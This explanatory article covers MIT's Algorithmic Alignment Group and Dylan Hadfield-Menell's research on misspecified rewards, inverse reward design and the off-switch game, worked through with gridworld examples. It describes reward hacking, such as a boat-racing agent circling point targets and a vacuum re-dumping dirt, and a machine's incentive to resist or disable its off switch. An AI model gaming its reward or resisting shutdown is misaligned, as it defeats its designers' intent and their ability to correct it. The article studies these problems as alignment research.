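# Misspecified rewards and misaligned objectives: the research of MIT's Algorithmic Alignment Group

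## What is the Algorithmic Alignment Group, and what problem does it study?

The Algorithmic Alignment Group is a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where it belongs to the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL). Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, leads the group. It works on AI alignment, the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to act in line with the goals of their users and of society. The theory behind its work starts from the difficulty that people rarely manage to write down everything they want from a machine, and a machine that optimizes an incomplete objective can seriously damage whatever the objective leaves out.

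The Algorithmic Alignment Group says on its website that it is committed to developing better concepts, algorithms and policies for making AI safer and more useful to society. It lists value learning, incentives, recommendation, debugging and policy as the areas it works in, and says it is part of CSAIL's Embodied Intelligence Group. In July 2026, Dylan Hadfield-Menell's own page listed him as Associate Professor of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science. There he describes research on more recent topics: examining the internals of modern AI systems, learning robustly from human feedback, and designing the social and multi-agent structures that could oversee such systems.

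### Berkeley first, then MIT

The founding ideas are older than the group. According to MIT EECS's *Department of EECS announces 2025 promotions and appointments* (2025), Hadfield-Menell earned his first degree at MIT and his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, joined the MIT faculty in 2021, and became an associate professor on July 1, 2025. When Filan (2021) published an interview with him in June 2021, he was a graduating student at Berkeley, advised by Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell.

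Most of the theory comes from three papers Hadfield-Menell co-wrote while at Berkeley. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot should treat the objective it receives as evidence about what its designer meant. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compared a machine's objective to a contract with gaps in it. Gillian Hadfield was then in the law school and economics department of the University of Southern California. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), written at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, examined when pursuing an incomplete objective leaves people worse off than before.

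None of these papers appears on the Algorithmic Alignment Group's *Research* page, which lists work from 2022 to 2025. The earliest papers listed cover recommender systems, formal contracts between learning agents, and tools for inspecting neural networks. From 2023, a much larger share of the papers is about language models, including work on red teaming (searching for inputs that make a model behave badly), the limits of training from human feedback, and adversarial training. Some older lines of research also continue. For example, a 2025 paper on "open-universe assistance games" builds directly on a model that Hadfield-Menell and his advisers published in 2016.

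### A robot, some grass and a strip of lava

*Inverse Reward Design* describes an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly. She expects it to encounter dirt paths and grass lawns, and prefers that it stay off the grass. She writes a *reward function*, a rule that assigns a number to each state or behaviour, and the robot tries to maximise that number. The robot performs well wherever Alice tests it, but she then deploys it somewhere with lava. It drives straight into the lava because she hadn't thought to include a penalty for it in the reward function.

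The standard mathematical model for such a story is the *Markov decision process* (MDP), which describes sequential choices using five parts: states (here, the robot's square on the map), actions (a step in one of four directions), transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the current state and action), a reward function, and a time horizon (the number of steps over which the robot plans). A *policy* gives the probability of taking each action in each state at each time step, and the optimal policy is the one with the highest expected total reward.

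Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors define the reward for a route $\xi$ as a weighted sum, $r(\xi; w) = w^\top \phi(\xi)$, where $\phi(\xi)$ lists the route's features and $w$ gives the weight of each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each square of dirt loses the robot 1 point, each square of grass loses it 3, and reaching the target earns 20. In Alice's test area, the robot can cross 4 squares of grass, for a total of $20 - 12 = 8$, or go round by 7 squares of dirt, for $20 - 7 = 13$. It goes round, as she hoped. If lava replaces the grass, the short route scores 20, because Alice gave lava no weight, and the dirt route still scores 13. If she had written down the penalty she really had in mind, 100 points per square of lava, the short route would have scored $-380$.

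A *true objective* is what the designer or user actually wants, and it is usually not written down in full. Alice's is expressed by the numbers she would have written if she could have thought of everything. The numbers she gave the robot express a *proxy objective*, or proxy reward, which stands in for the true one. *Misspecification* is any difference between the two that can change behaviour. In a world without lava, both sets of weights give every possible route the same total, so Alice could have tested the robot there for years without discovering the problem. She could not have found it in the formalism either, because an MDP takes its reward function as given and contains no information about where that function came from.

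Lava may not even score zero. In the original story, the reward depends on a perception system that sorts terrain into the types Alice trained it on. Lava is none of these, so its classification is meaningless and its reward is arbitrary, possibly positive.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an early research agenda by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, names two problems that come from having the wrong objective function. A *negative side effect* is harm to something the proxy left out, such as the lava in Alice's case. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on the proxy in a way that defeats its purpose. Suppose Alice's robot has two sensors that always agreed during testing about where the target was, but in the new place some squares look like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. If Alice attached the reward to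 the sensor that now errs, the robot will drive to those squares and stop, with a high score but without having reached the target. In a well-known case outside the gridworld, OpenAI rewarded a learning system for points in a boat-racing video game. The system learned to circle the point-giving targets indefinitely and never finished the race.

In economics, the *principal* is the party who wants something done, such as an employer, and the *agent* is the party who acts on the principal's behalf, such as an employee. Economists have long studied how the agent's incentives diverge from the principal's interests. Here Alice is the principal and the robot is the agent. The comparison holds up well, except that the robot has no desires of its own, as an employee would. The whole conflict therefore comes from the gap between what Alice knows about her wishes and what she managed to put into the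 reward. If she could state the correct reward function, she could simply install it. Hadfield-Menell's 2021 Berkeley dissertation is accordingly titled *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*.

### Why measurement matters

Hadfield-Menell thinks oversights like Alice's have a more systematic cause than bad luck or a careless engineer. "You often get what you can measure," he writes in a short Future of Life Institute profile, *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*. He worries that this favours simple measures of value, and that AI systems will divert more and more resources towards them and away from the rest of what people care about. He says he is motivated by wanting technology to support "a rich and diverse set of values".

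In Imbue's May 2021 interview *Dylan Hadfield-Menell, UC Berkeley/MIT*, recorded shortly before he joined the MIT faculty, Hadfield-Menell also contrasted predicting the pixels of an image with deciding how a system ought to behave. A pixel prediction is right or wrong regardless of what anyone wants, but deciding how a system ought to behave requires asking who built it and what they wanted from it. He described most of his research as a study of how people pass that information on.

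He also sets a modest standard for success. In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, a later interview, he says he usually measures safety against having no robot at all. His example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose goal is to suck up as much dirt as possible. It can do best by dumping the dirt back on the clean floor and collecting it again, so its owner would be better off without it.

### Learning the objective from a person

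If Alice cannot write her objective down, the robot might work it out by watching her. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave this idea its standard form in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that scores well under a given reward function. *Inverse reinforcement learning* instead assumes that observed behaviour is optimal and looks for a reward function that would explain it. If Alice always walks round lawns, a reward function that penalises walking on grass explains her route better than one that doesn't. Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour equally well, so an algorithm needs another criterion for choosing among them.

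In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) found two flaws in aligning a robot by having it infer a person's goals from her behavior and adopt them as its own. First, a robot that watches a person in the morning would infer a strong desire for coffee and start to want coffee itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the fixed goal of getting the person what she wants. Second, the method assumes that the person behaves optimally while the robot watches, but making coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor way to teach. A good teacher would slow down, explain the steps and show the robot where the spare beans are.

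To address this, they modeled the situation as a game with two players, a human and a robot, who both receive the human's reward. Only the human knows what that reward is. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward and revises these probabilities as it observes the human; the revised probabilities are its *posterior*. Teaching by the human and learning by the robot both raise the shared reward, so neither behavior has to be programmed separately. They also proved that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state of the world and the robot's posterior, which makes the game much easier to solve than cooperative games with hidden information are in general. Models of this type are now called *assistance games*.

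A toy problem from the paper shows why efficient behaviour can be bad teaching. A person values each paperclip at $\theta$ and each staple at $1 - \theta$, where $\theta$ is between 0 and 1 and unknown to the robot. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. When $\theta$ is 0.52, she very slightly prefers paperclips. If she considered only the value of her own two items, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot starts with every value of $\theta$ equally likely and assumes she acts optimally, so it would conclude only that $\theta$ is above one half. Its average estimate would be 0.75, and it would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she instead makes one paperclip and one staple, she gives up 0.04 at the start, but the robot infers that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

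Watching and teaching both depend on the person remaining able to influence the machine. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied a machine that could prevent this. A machine with a fixed goal has an incentive to keep running, even if no one built in a survival instinct, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. In their game, the robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human; announce its plan and wait, so that she can allow it or switch the robot off; or turn itself off, for a payoff of zero. As in the cooperative game, the robot's goal is to benefit the human, but it is unsure what would benefit her.

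Return to Alice's robot, this time facing a red patch of ground. Suppose it assigns a probability of 60% to firm clay, in which case crossing is worth 10 to Alice, and 40% to lava, in which case crossing costs her 10. Acting at once has an expected value of $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$. Waiting is worth more. Alice can see what the patch is and will permit only the good crossing, so the expected value is $0.6 \times 10 = 6$. For a human who always judges correctly, the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

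$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U_a, 0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U_a], 0),$$

where $U_a$ is the worth of the action to her and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the robot's expectation. This quantity is never negative, and it is above zero whenever the robot gives some probability both to the action's being good and to its being bad. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone, because a press of the switch carries information about the very thing it is trying to maximize.

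This differs from the familiar result for MDPs, where an agent that is unsure of its reward function and cannot learn more about it can replace the possibilities with their average and behave exactly as before. Here, the robot can learn more from whether Alice uses the switch. If it used only the average, it would get 2, which is positive, and cross.

Real people make mistakes, and the paper's own example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which had better not defer to a toddler with a big red button. To cover such cases the authors let the robot's belief about $U_a$ follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. They then derived

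$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot{\pi}] - |\mu| \Pr(C).$$

Here $\dot{\pi}$ measures how much more readily the human permits an action as its value to her rises, and $\Pr(C)$ is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. Deferring benefits a very uncertain robot whose human reliably tells good actions from bad, but not a confident robot whose human is erratic. If the robot is completely certain of the objective, deferring is optimal only if the human never errs. Only in this extreme case does the solution require persuading the robot that the human is perfectly rational, though Schmidt Sciences describes this as the only solution to the game. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a human who signals her preferences and reaches a compatible conclusion, that when her rationality is limited, the robot will leave the switch working only if it is uncertain.

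Designers cannot simply maximize the robot's uncertainty, because a robot with no idea what people want cannot choose a useful action to propose. The paper also points out that in its model, the human's decision is the only source of information about the objective. If the robot had another source, it might do better to disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself.

In all of this work, the robot learns from what a person does. Alice instead wrote a reward function, which is more common. *Inverse Reward Design* has the robot treat that function, too, as evidence of what she wants.

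## How can a machine infer what its designer meant from the reward it was given?

Inverse reward design treats the reward function a person wrote as evidence about the one she intended. If Alice writes a reward function for her robot, the robot infers which true objectives would have led a reasonably competent designer to write it for the environment Alice was picturing. If several very different objectives would have done so, the robot remains uncertain about which is right and accounts for that uncertainty when it plans.

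Designers ordinarily treat the written reward as final. In his dissertation, Hadfield-Menell likens this to compiling a program. Designers can't specify by hand how a robot should respond to every possible camera image, so they describe a goal, and an optimization algorithm converts it into behaviour as a compiler converts source code into machine code. If the designer forgot something, the behaviour won't account for it. An early abstract by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gives the example of a designer who thinks only of clean roads and writes a reward that makes a car drive too fast on snow.

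A robot needs more than uncertainty about its objective, because if it doubted every number in its reward equally, it would have no basis for choosing an action. Alice's robot should trust what she wrote about dirt and grass but doubt what she wrote, or left out, about lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot decide which numbers to trust based on the environment Alice designed the reward for.

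### The reward design problem and its inverse

A *world model* is a Markov decision process without its reward function. Writing a reward to go with it is a problem in its own right, which Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto formalized as the *reward design problem*. It has four parts:

- the true reward function $r^*$;
- a world model $\tilde{M}$, in which the designer expects the robot to operate;
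- a set $\tilde{\mathcal{R}}$ of proxy reward functions she could write;
- an agent model $\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{r}, \tilde{M})$, which gives the probability of each route the robot might take if she hands it the proxy $\tilde{r}$.

The designer has to choose $\tilde{r}$ so that the robot's behaviour in $\tilde{M}$ scores well on $r^*$. Singh and his co-authors observed that a robot with limited abilities may do better with a proxy that differs from the true objective. In inverse reward design, the designer's abilities are limited instead, and her proxy differs from the true objective because she makes mistakes.

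In the inverse problem, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) restates it, the robot has to infer the intended reward $r^*$ from the proxy the designer chose. It also knows which other proxies the designer could have chosen and what behaviour each would produce in the training environment. The problem resembles inverse reinforcement learning, except that the robot observes a written reward function instead of behaviour.

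The two reward functions are linked by the assumption that a designer is more likely to write a proxy the better the behaviour it produces in the training environment, as judged by the true reward. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that this reflects how people build such systems, by adjusting the reward until the behaviour in some test environment looks right. The assumption does not constrain the behaviour the proxy would produce in other environments.

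### How likely was she to write that?

Write $\tilde{w}$ for the weights in the proxy and $w^*$ for the weights in the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn the assumption into a formula:

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M})\right]\right).$$

The left side is the probability that a designer with true weights $w^*$, working with the training environment $\tilde{M}$, writes the proxy $\tilde{w}$. On the right, $w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)$ is the true value to her of a route $\xi$ with features $\phi(\xi)$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages this value over the routes the robot would take if it used the proxy to choose. The symbol $\propto$ means "proportional to".

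The number $\beta$ represents how good a designer the robot assumes she is. At $\beta = 0$, she writes proxies at random, so the robot can learn nothing from her choice. When $\beta$ is very large, she almost always writes one of the best proxies available. The agent model similarly allows for imperfect routes. It makes the probability of a route proportional to $\exp(\tilde{w}^\top\phi(\xi))$, so a route that scores one point higher on the proxy is about 2.7 times as likely.

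To illustrate the inference with invented numbers, suppose Alice loses 0.1 points for each step the robot takes and gains 1 point when it reaches the target. In the training world, a 4-step route crosses one square of grass, and an 8-step detour stays on dirt. The robot does not know whether grass is harmless or Alice truly loses 1 point per square. If grass is harmless, the short route is worth $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$ to her and the detour $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$. If she loses 1 point per square, the short route is worth $-0.4$ and the detour is still worth 0.2. For simplicity, assume that the robot always takes the route its proxy scores highest and that Alice can write only two proxies, one that sends it over the grass and one that sends it along the detour. She writes the detour proxy.

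With $\beta = 5$, a designer who truly minds the grass would write this proxy with probability

$$\frac{e^{5 \times 0.2}}{e^{5 \times 0.2} + e^{5 \times (-0.4)}} \approx 0.95.$$

For a designer who doesn't mind the grass, the same calculation gives $e^{1}/(e^{1} + e^{3}) \approx 0.12$. If the robot assigned the two cases equal probability beforehand, its probability that Alice minds the grass is now $0.95/(0.95 + 0.12)$, or about 89%. With $\beta = 1$ that probability would be only 62%, because a careless designer could easily have written the proxy by mistake.

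### The posterior, and why it is hard to compute

Those steps are an application of Bayes' rule. The robot begins with a *prior* $P(w)$, the probability it gives to each possible set of true weights before it sees the proxy, and multiplies it by the probability that a designer with those weights would have written what Alice wrote. Let $\tilde{\phi}$ be the average features of the routes that her proxy produces in the training environment. The posterior is then

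$$P(w = w^* \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta w^\top \tilde{\phi})}{\tilde{Z}(w)}\, P(w), \qquad \tilde{Z}(w) = \int \exp\left(\beta w^\top \tilde{\phi}(v)\right) dv,$$

where $v$ runs over every proxy she could have written and $\tilde{\phi}(v)$ is the average behaviour that $v$ would produce.

The *normalizing constant* $\tilde{Z}(w)$ turns the scores of the available proxies into probabilities that add up to one. In the grass example, it was the two-term sum in the denominator. The detour is worth 0.2 to Alice whether or not she minds grass, so the numerators are identical, and without the denominators the robot would have stayed at 50%. The robot learned something only because a designer who didn't mind grass could have got 0.6 by writing the other proxy, and Alice didn't write it.

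Real designers choose from a vast or infinite set of proxies, and the robot must solve a planning problem for each one to find out what behaviour would follow. Statisticians call this kind of problem *doubly intractable*. Bayes' rule already contains a sum over all possible true weights, which standard sampling methods can avoid because it is the same for every candidate $w$, but they can't avoid $\tilde{Z}(w)$ in the same way because it changes with $w$.

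One way round the difficulty is to sample. The robot draws $N$ sets of weights $w_i$, plans with each in the training environment, records the resulting features $\phi_i$, and replaces the integral with a sum:

$$\hat{Z}(w) = \exp(\beta w^\top \phi_w) + \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \exp(\beta w^\top \phi_i).$$

The term in front comes from treating the candidate $w$ itself as a proxy Alice could have written, with $\phi_w$ the features of the behaviour it would produce. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found by experiment that including this term helped, and the grass example suggests why. The term adds the option that a designer who didn't mind grass would have preferred. Without it, if every sampled proxy happened to send the robot round by the dirt, the sum would miss that option and the two hypotheses would again look equally good.

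The other approximation sums over routes, with no need to consider alternative proxies:

$$Z(w) = \left(\int \exp(w^\top \phi(\xi))\, d\xi\right)^{\beta}.$$

Putting this in the denominator gives the formula that maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method, would use after $\beta$ demonstrations with features $\tilde{\phi}$. The robot plans with Alice's proxy in the training environment, then treats the resulting behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it $\beta$ times. A higher $\beta$ means the robot assumes Alice is a better designer, so it counts more demonstrations. In the grass example with $\beta = 5$, five imaginary demonstrations of the detour give a probability of about 92% that Alice minds the grass, close to the exact 89%. Reducing the proxy to behaviour loses little here, because the method already assumes that the proxy only indicates which behaviour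 is good in the training environment.

Shifting the features of every route in the training environment by the same amount $\phi_0$ changes neither the exact posterior nor the version with imaginary demonstrations. The shift multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by $\exp(\beta w^\top \phi_0)$, which cancels. Without this property, the robot would favour any hypothesis that raised the score of all routes equally, such as one that made the target worth a million, even though Alice's choice of proxy doesn't support it.

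### What the robot concludes about lava

Suppose now that the lava weight may be $-5$, 0 or $+5$, and that the robot initially assigns these values equal probability. The training world has no lava, so $\tilde{\phi}$ contains zero squares of lava whatever proxy Alice writes. Neither the numerator nor the normalizing constant depends on which of the three weights is true, so each weight keeps its probability of one third. Alice's proxy in effect gave lava a weight of 0, but the robot would have behaved identically in training if she had typed $-5$ or $+5$, so the 0 carries no information about the true weight.

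In the new world lava replaces the grass on the short route, which still takes 4 steps. The detour still takes 8.

| Lava weight | Short route over lava | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| $-5$ | $-4.4$ | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| $+5$ | 5.6 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Worst case | $-4.4$ | 0.2 |

A robot that maximizes average reward crosses the lava, even though its uncertainty is exactly what it should be. The uncertainty makes no difference because a robot that can't learn more about its reward function plans with the average weights. The average lava weight is 0, the same as in the literal proxy. A robot that judges each route by its worst case takes the detour, which earns 0.4 less reward than crossing if the lava turns out to be harmless.

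Filan objected that standard decision theory tells an agent to maximize expected utility. Hadfield-Menell granted that the average is a reasonable guess about a state the designer never considered. For all the robot knows, the red patch could be a magic carpet that carries it straight to the target. But he defended caution as a way to add knowledge that the prior lacks, since surprises in the real world include catastrophes and dead ends. The table partly supports him. If the three weights had probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, the average lava weight would be $-0.5$, the short route would be worth 0.1 on average, and a robot that maximized expected reward would take the detour too. A designer could therefore replace the worst-case rule with a suitably pessimistic prior. Hadfield-Menell favors the rule because it doesn't require her to specify in advance which failures to expect or how likely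 they are.

The same reasoning applies to reward hacking. The robot whose two sensors stopped agreeing would have behaved the same way in training if Alice had attached the reward to the other sensor, so it treats both choices as equally likely to be what she meant. A square that looks like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other scores well under one choice and badly under the other. Because the robot judges a square by its worst case, it heads for a target that both sensors recognize.

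### Two ways to plan for the worst

The later *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the aim as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the plausible weights. Low variance would be a poor guide by itself, since a route certain to lose 3 points has no variance at all. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a finite set of weights $\{w_i\}$ from the posterior and look for the route with the best worst case over that set. They consider two versions. The whole-route rule finds the single set of weights that is worst for the route overall:

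$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\, \min_{i}\, w_i^\top \phi(\xi).$$

The step-by-step rule lets the worst weights change from one time step $t$ to the next, where $s_t$ is the robot's state at that step:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi} \sum_{t}\, \min_{i}\, w_i^\top \phi(s_t).$$

Suppose a 4-step route crosses one square of lava and one of ice, both new to the robot, and the robot has drawn two samples. In one, lava is worth $-5$ and ice $+5$, and in the other the values are reversed. The two values cancel in either sample, so the whole-route rule scores the route at 0.6, and a robot using that rule might well choose it. The step-by-step rule counts $-5$ for the lava and $-5$ for the ice, for a score of $-9.4$.

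The step-by-step rule is more pessimistic, since it may combine worst-case values that no single sample contains. But in a preliminary comparison, Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors found it substantially more robust. They suspect this is because of the sampling. The whole-route rule accounts for every danger only if one sample has the worst value for all the terrain types at once, whereas the step-by-step rule can take the worst value for each type from a different sample. With five new terrains, each independently worth $-5$, 0 or $+5$ with equal probability, only one sample in 243 would have $-5$ for all five. The whole-route rule also makes planning harder, because a route's score may no longer split into separate scores for its states, in which case the problem is no longer an ordinary Markov decision process.

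### Rewards need a reference point

Hadfield-Menell told Filan that his first cautious planner failed completely, and that it took him a long time to find out why. The cause was a property that had been convenient during inference: adding a constant to every route's reward leaves the posterior unchanged. The data therefore cannot determine the constant, and each sampled reward function comes with an arbitrary one. These constants can change which route a robot chooses when it looks for the worst case, though they are harmless when it compares routes by their average reward, because they then raise or lower all the routes together.

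In the lava example, suppose the sample with a lava weight of 0 has a constant of $-20$. Under that sample, the short route now scores $-19.4$ and the detour $-19.8$, while the scores under the other two samples stay the same. These are the lowest scores for both routes, so the robot compares only them, ignores the sample in which lava is a disaster, and drives over the lava.

The choice of zero point in the features causes the same trouble. Suppose the features are recoded so that the short route over the lava always scores 0 and the detour is scored relative to it. The detour then scores 4.6 if lava is worth $-5$, $-0.4$ if it is worth 0, and $-5.4$ if it is worth $+5$. Because the detour's worst case is now below zero, the "cautious" robot crosses the lava to avoid the risk of missing a reward. In general, the option set to zero wins unless another option beats it under every sampled weight.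 The zero point is usually an accident of how somebody encoded the features, so that accident would determine which option the robot treats as safe.

Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors therefore subtract a reference value $c_i$ from the reward under each sample $w_i$, and they tried three choices. One sets the features of the starting state to zero, so that the robot tends to stay where it is when its reward estimates vary widely. If the lava route were the only way to the target, for example, its worst case of $-4.4$ would be below the 0 for staying put. Another choice uses the average features from training, $\tilde{\phi}$, so that the robot falls back on behaviour like what Alice's proxy produced there. The remaining choice compares a route with everything else available:

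$$c_i = \log \int \exp(w_i^\top \phi(\xi))\, d\xi.$$

Subtracting this turns the score into the log probability of the route under $w_i$, which favours routes that compare fairly well with the alternatives no matter which sample is right.

The choice changes what the robot does in the small example. When routes are measured against the training detour, the short route has a worst case of $-4.6$ and the detour scores 0 under every sample, so the robot takes the detour. With the log formula and only these two routes, the worst cases are about $-4.6$ for the short route and $-5.4$ for the detour, so the robot takes the short route. In the authors' comparison, the training features worked best. They think this is because their test worlds resembled the training worlds, and a robot could usually still find a route like the ones it knew. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

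Hadfield-Menell concludes from this that a robot cannot work out what to do when it doesn't know what to do, so somebody has to specify a fallback, which the mathematics requires in the form of a reference point. Filan finds the text editor Emacs, which does exactly what he types, easier to predict than Google's search engine, which guesses what he wants, and he would like powerful AI systems to be predictable too. Hadfield-Menell replied that for complex tasks "often predictable means predictably bad". Choosing the fallback partly addresses Filan's worry, because the designer at least knows what the robot will do when it is very unsure.

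### Reading a reward as a listener reads a sentence

People make similar inferences whenever they talk. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are. The sentence doesn't strictly imply this, but a speaker who meant all would have said so. Linguists call this *pragmatic* interpretation. In formal models of it, a speaker chooses words for their effect on an imagined literal listener, and a pragmatic listener reasons backwards from those words to the speaker's meaning. In inverse reward design, the literal listener corresponds to a robot that simply obeys its proxy, the speaker to Alice, and the pragmatic listener to a robot that infers her true objective.

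*Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), which Hadfield-Menell co-wrote after moving to MIT, made the correspondence exact. In its example, an expert teaches a novice to forage for mushrooms. The expert can give an instruction ("pick that one") or a description ("blue ones are bad"), and chooses whichever will bring the novice the most reward. The choice depends on the *horizon*, the number of mushroom patches the expert has in mind, of which only the first is in view. In simulations with nine kinds of mushroom and three to a patch, experts who considered only the visible patch often gave instructions or exaggerated descriptions. Those with a horizon of more than two patches used only descriptions, because these would still help at later patches.

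If the novice knows the expert's horizon, inferring the expert's preferences from their words is equivalent to inverse reward design. The novice can then learn about mushrooms the expert never mentioned. This helps most when the expert had a short horizon and wasn't trying to teach anything general. But when the expert had a single patch in mind and the novice assumed a longer horizon, the novice overgeneralized and did worse than a listener who took the words literally. Sumers and colleagues reduced this risk by having the novice infer the horizon along with the preferences, which led to more conservative conclusions. The experts and novices were simulated, so the results do not show that human speakers choose their words this way.

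Alice's robot would make the equivalent mistake if it were wrong about which environment she had in mind. Suppose it believed that her training world had lava on the short route, when she had never thought of lava. In that world, her proxy would have sent the robot across the lava, and a designer who knew that lava was worth $-5$ would be very unlikely to write such a proxy. With $\beta = 5$ and the same choice between a proxy that crosses and one that goes round, the probability of $-5$ would fall from one third to less than one in ten billion. A sample from that posterior would almost never contain the weight that makes lava dangerous, so planning for the worst case in the sample would not keep the robot off it.

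The training environment may be the test area where Alice adjusted the reward, and the robot can have an exact record of that. It may also be Alice's mental picture of where the robot will work, which the robot would have to estimate. Hadfield-Menell pointed out to Filan that designers don't choose test environments at random. They tend to include whatever they think matters, and a designer who realizes that the robot might meet lava can add some to the test area and see what the robot does.

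## How well does inverse reward design work?

Inverse reward design works well in the small simulated worlds built to test it. Researchers have much less evidence about how it performs with real designers, and almost none from realistic environments.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues first tested inverse reward design in Lavaland, a gridworld based on Alice's story. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map is 5% lava, with dirt and grass in the same ratio as before. One robot treated the proxy reward as the true reward. Others used inverse reward design, each with one of the two approximations described earlier, and planned for the worst case. The researchers measured the share of runs in which a robot touched lava.

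### Four versions of Lavaland

In two versions, the robot is given an indicator for each type of terrain. The side-effect version includes an indicator for lava even though the training map has none, so the robot can distinguish lava from other terrain. The reward-hacking version uses the two sensors described earlier, with three features from each, and their readings differ on lava. The researchers picked the proxy at random in both versions.

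A real robot would have no indicator for terrain that nobody had planned for, so the other two versions remove it. The robot receives 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a bell-curve distribution that depends on the terrain. Alice intends a reward of $+1$ for the target, $+0.1$ for dirt and $-0.2$ for grass, and forgets that lava might exist. In the raw-observation version, the researchers "sampled 1000 examples of grass, dirt, and target" and fitted a linear regression that predicts the reward from the 50 numbers. In the classifier version, a program first labels every square as dirt, grass or target, and the reward depends on the label.

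A robot can avoid lava here without having any concept of it. Suppose each square were described by only two numbers: $(1, 0)$ for dirt, $(2, 0)$ for grass and $(1, 5)$ for lava. The second number is always zero in training, so its weight doesn't affect what the robot does there, and the posterior leaves that weight undetermined. If the sampled weights run from $-1$ to $+1$, a square of lava could be worth anything from 5 points less than dirt to 5 points more, so a robot that plans for the worst case goes around it.

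The researchers report their results in bar charts, without percentages in the text. With ready-made indicators, the robots that used inverse reward design reliably avoided both the lava and the squares that fooled one sensor. Results with raw observations were similar. The classifier version was much harder for every robot, including the one that took its reward literally.

The literal robot did worse there because the classifier has to give lava one of its three labels, none of which is lava, and any square labelled as the target attracts the robot. If a map had five squares of lava and each had a one-in-three chance of being labelled as the target, there would be an 87% chance of at least one false target. Inverse reward design did worse because it had to fit behaviour planned on the labels using a reward that is linear in the raw numbers, and the labels are not a linear function of those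 numbers. It had to find weights that reproduced the behaviour and also work out which of them were uncertain. In the raw-observation version, the proxy was already linear in the raw numbers, so finding weights that fit was easy.

These results are encouraging, but the test was lenient. The measure ignores whether the robot reached the target, so a robot that never moved would have had a perfect score. The planner also had an advantage because the researchers tuned it before the main experiment. They tried every combination of planning rule and reference point on the side-effect and reward-hacking versions, and the step-by-step rule with the average features from training worked best. The researchers also didn't compare the planner with a robot that simply avoided anything unfamiliar, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the benefit came from reasoning about Alice.

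### Where the method breaks down

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that avoids unfamiliar terrain also avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold. The robot's posterior does not distinguish the gold from lava, so it avoids both when it plans for the worst case.

Computing time is another obstacle. Planning separately for each alternative proxy is quick on a small grid, but if learning a single behaviour took a day, a sample of 1,000 alternatives would take 1,000 days of computing.

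The reward also has to be a weighted sum of features, and the true reward, or something close to it, has to be among the candidates. The researchers note that this would probably not hold if the robot saw terrain as red, green and blue values. In their pictures of Lavaland, grass is green, lava is red and the target is yellow, which on a screen is red plus green. Any weighted sum of the colour values therefore gives a pure yellow square the combined score of a red square and a green one. If lava and grass both score below zero, the target must score lower than either. No choice of weights expresses what Alice wants, so the robot cannot infer it however much evidence it receives.

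Finally, the method assumes that designers make mistakes at random, with no habitual blind spots. The Lavaland experiments had no human participants, so the researchers could not check this assumption. They proposed to study biased errors and run experiments with people later.

### Asking about second-best behaviour

Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be "key to addressing misspecified objectives". In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Sören Mindermann, Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave and Hadfield-Menell worked out how a system could choose those questions.

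Their example is a program that buys plane tickets. Alice wants cheap flights but would pay $5 extra to avoid a layover and $3 extra to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until the program picks the best flight in the training list, a $7 nonstop. She forgets to penalize overnight flights because the program never wrongly picked one in training, and it later buys one. Ordinary inverse reward design could not have prevented this, because her final proxy only shows that she likes the $7 flight best. The active version has her choose between two reward functions, one that would buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would buy an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is her favourite, but choosing the $8 one shows that she would pay $2 more to avoid flying overnight.

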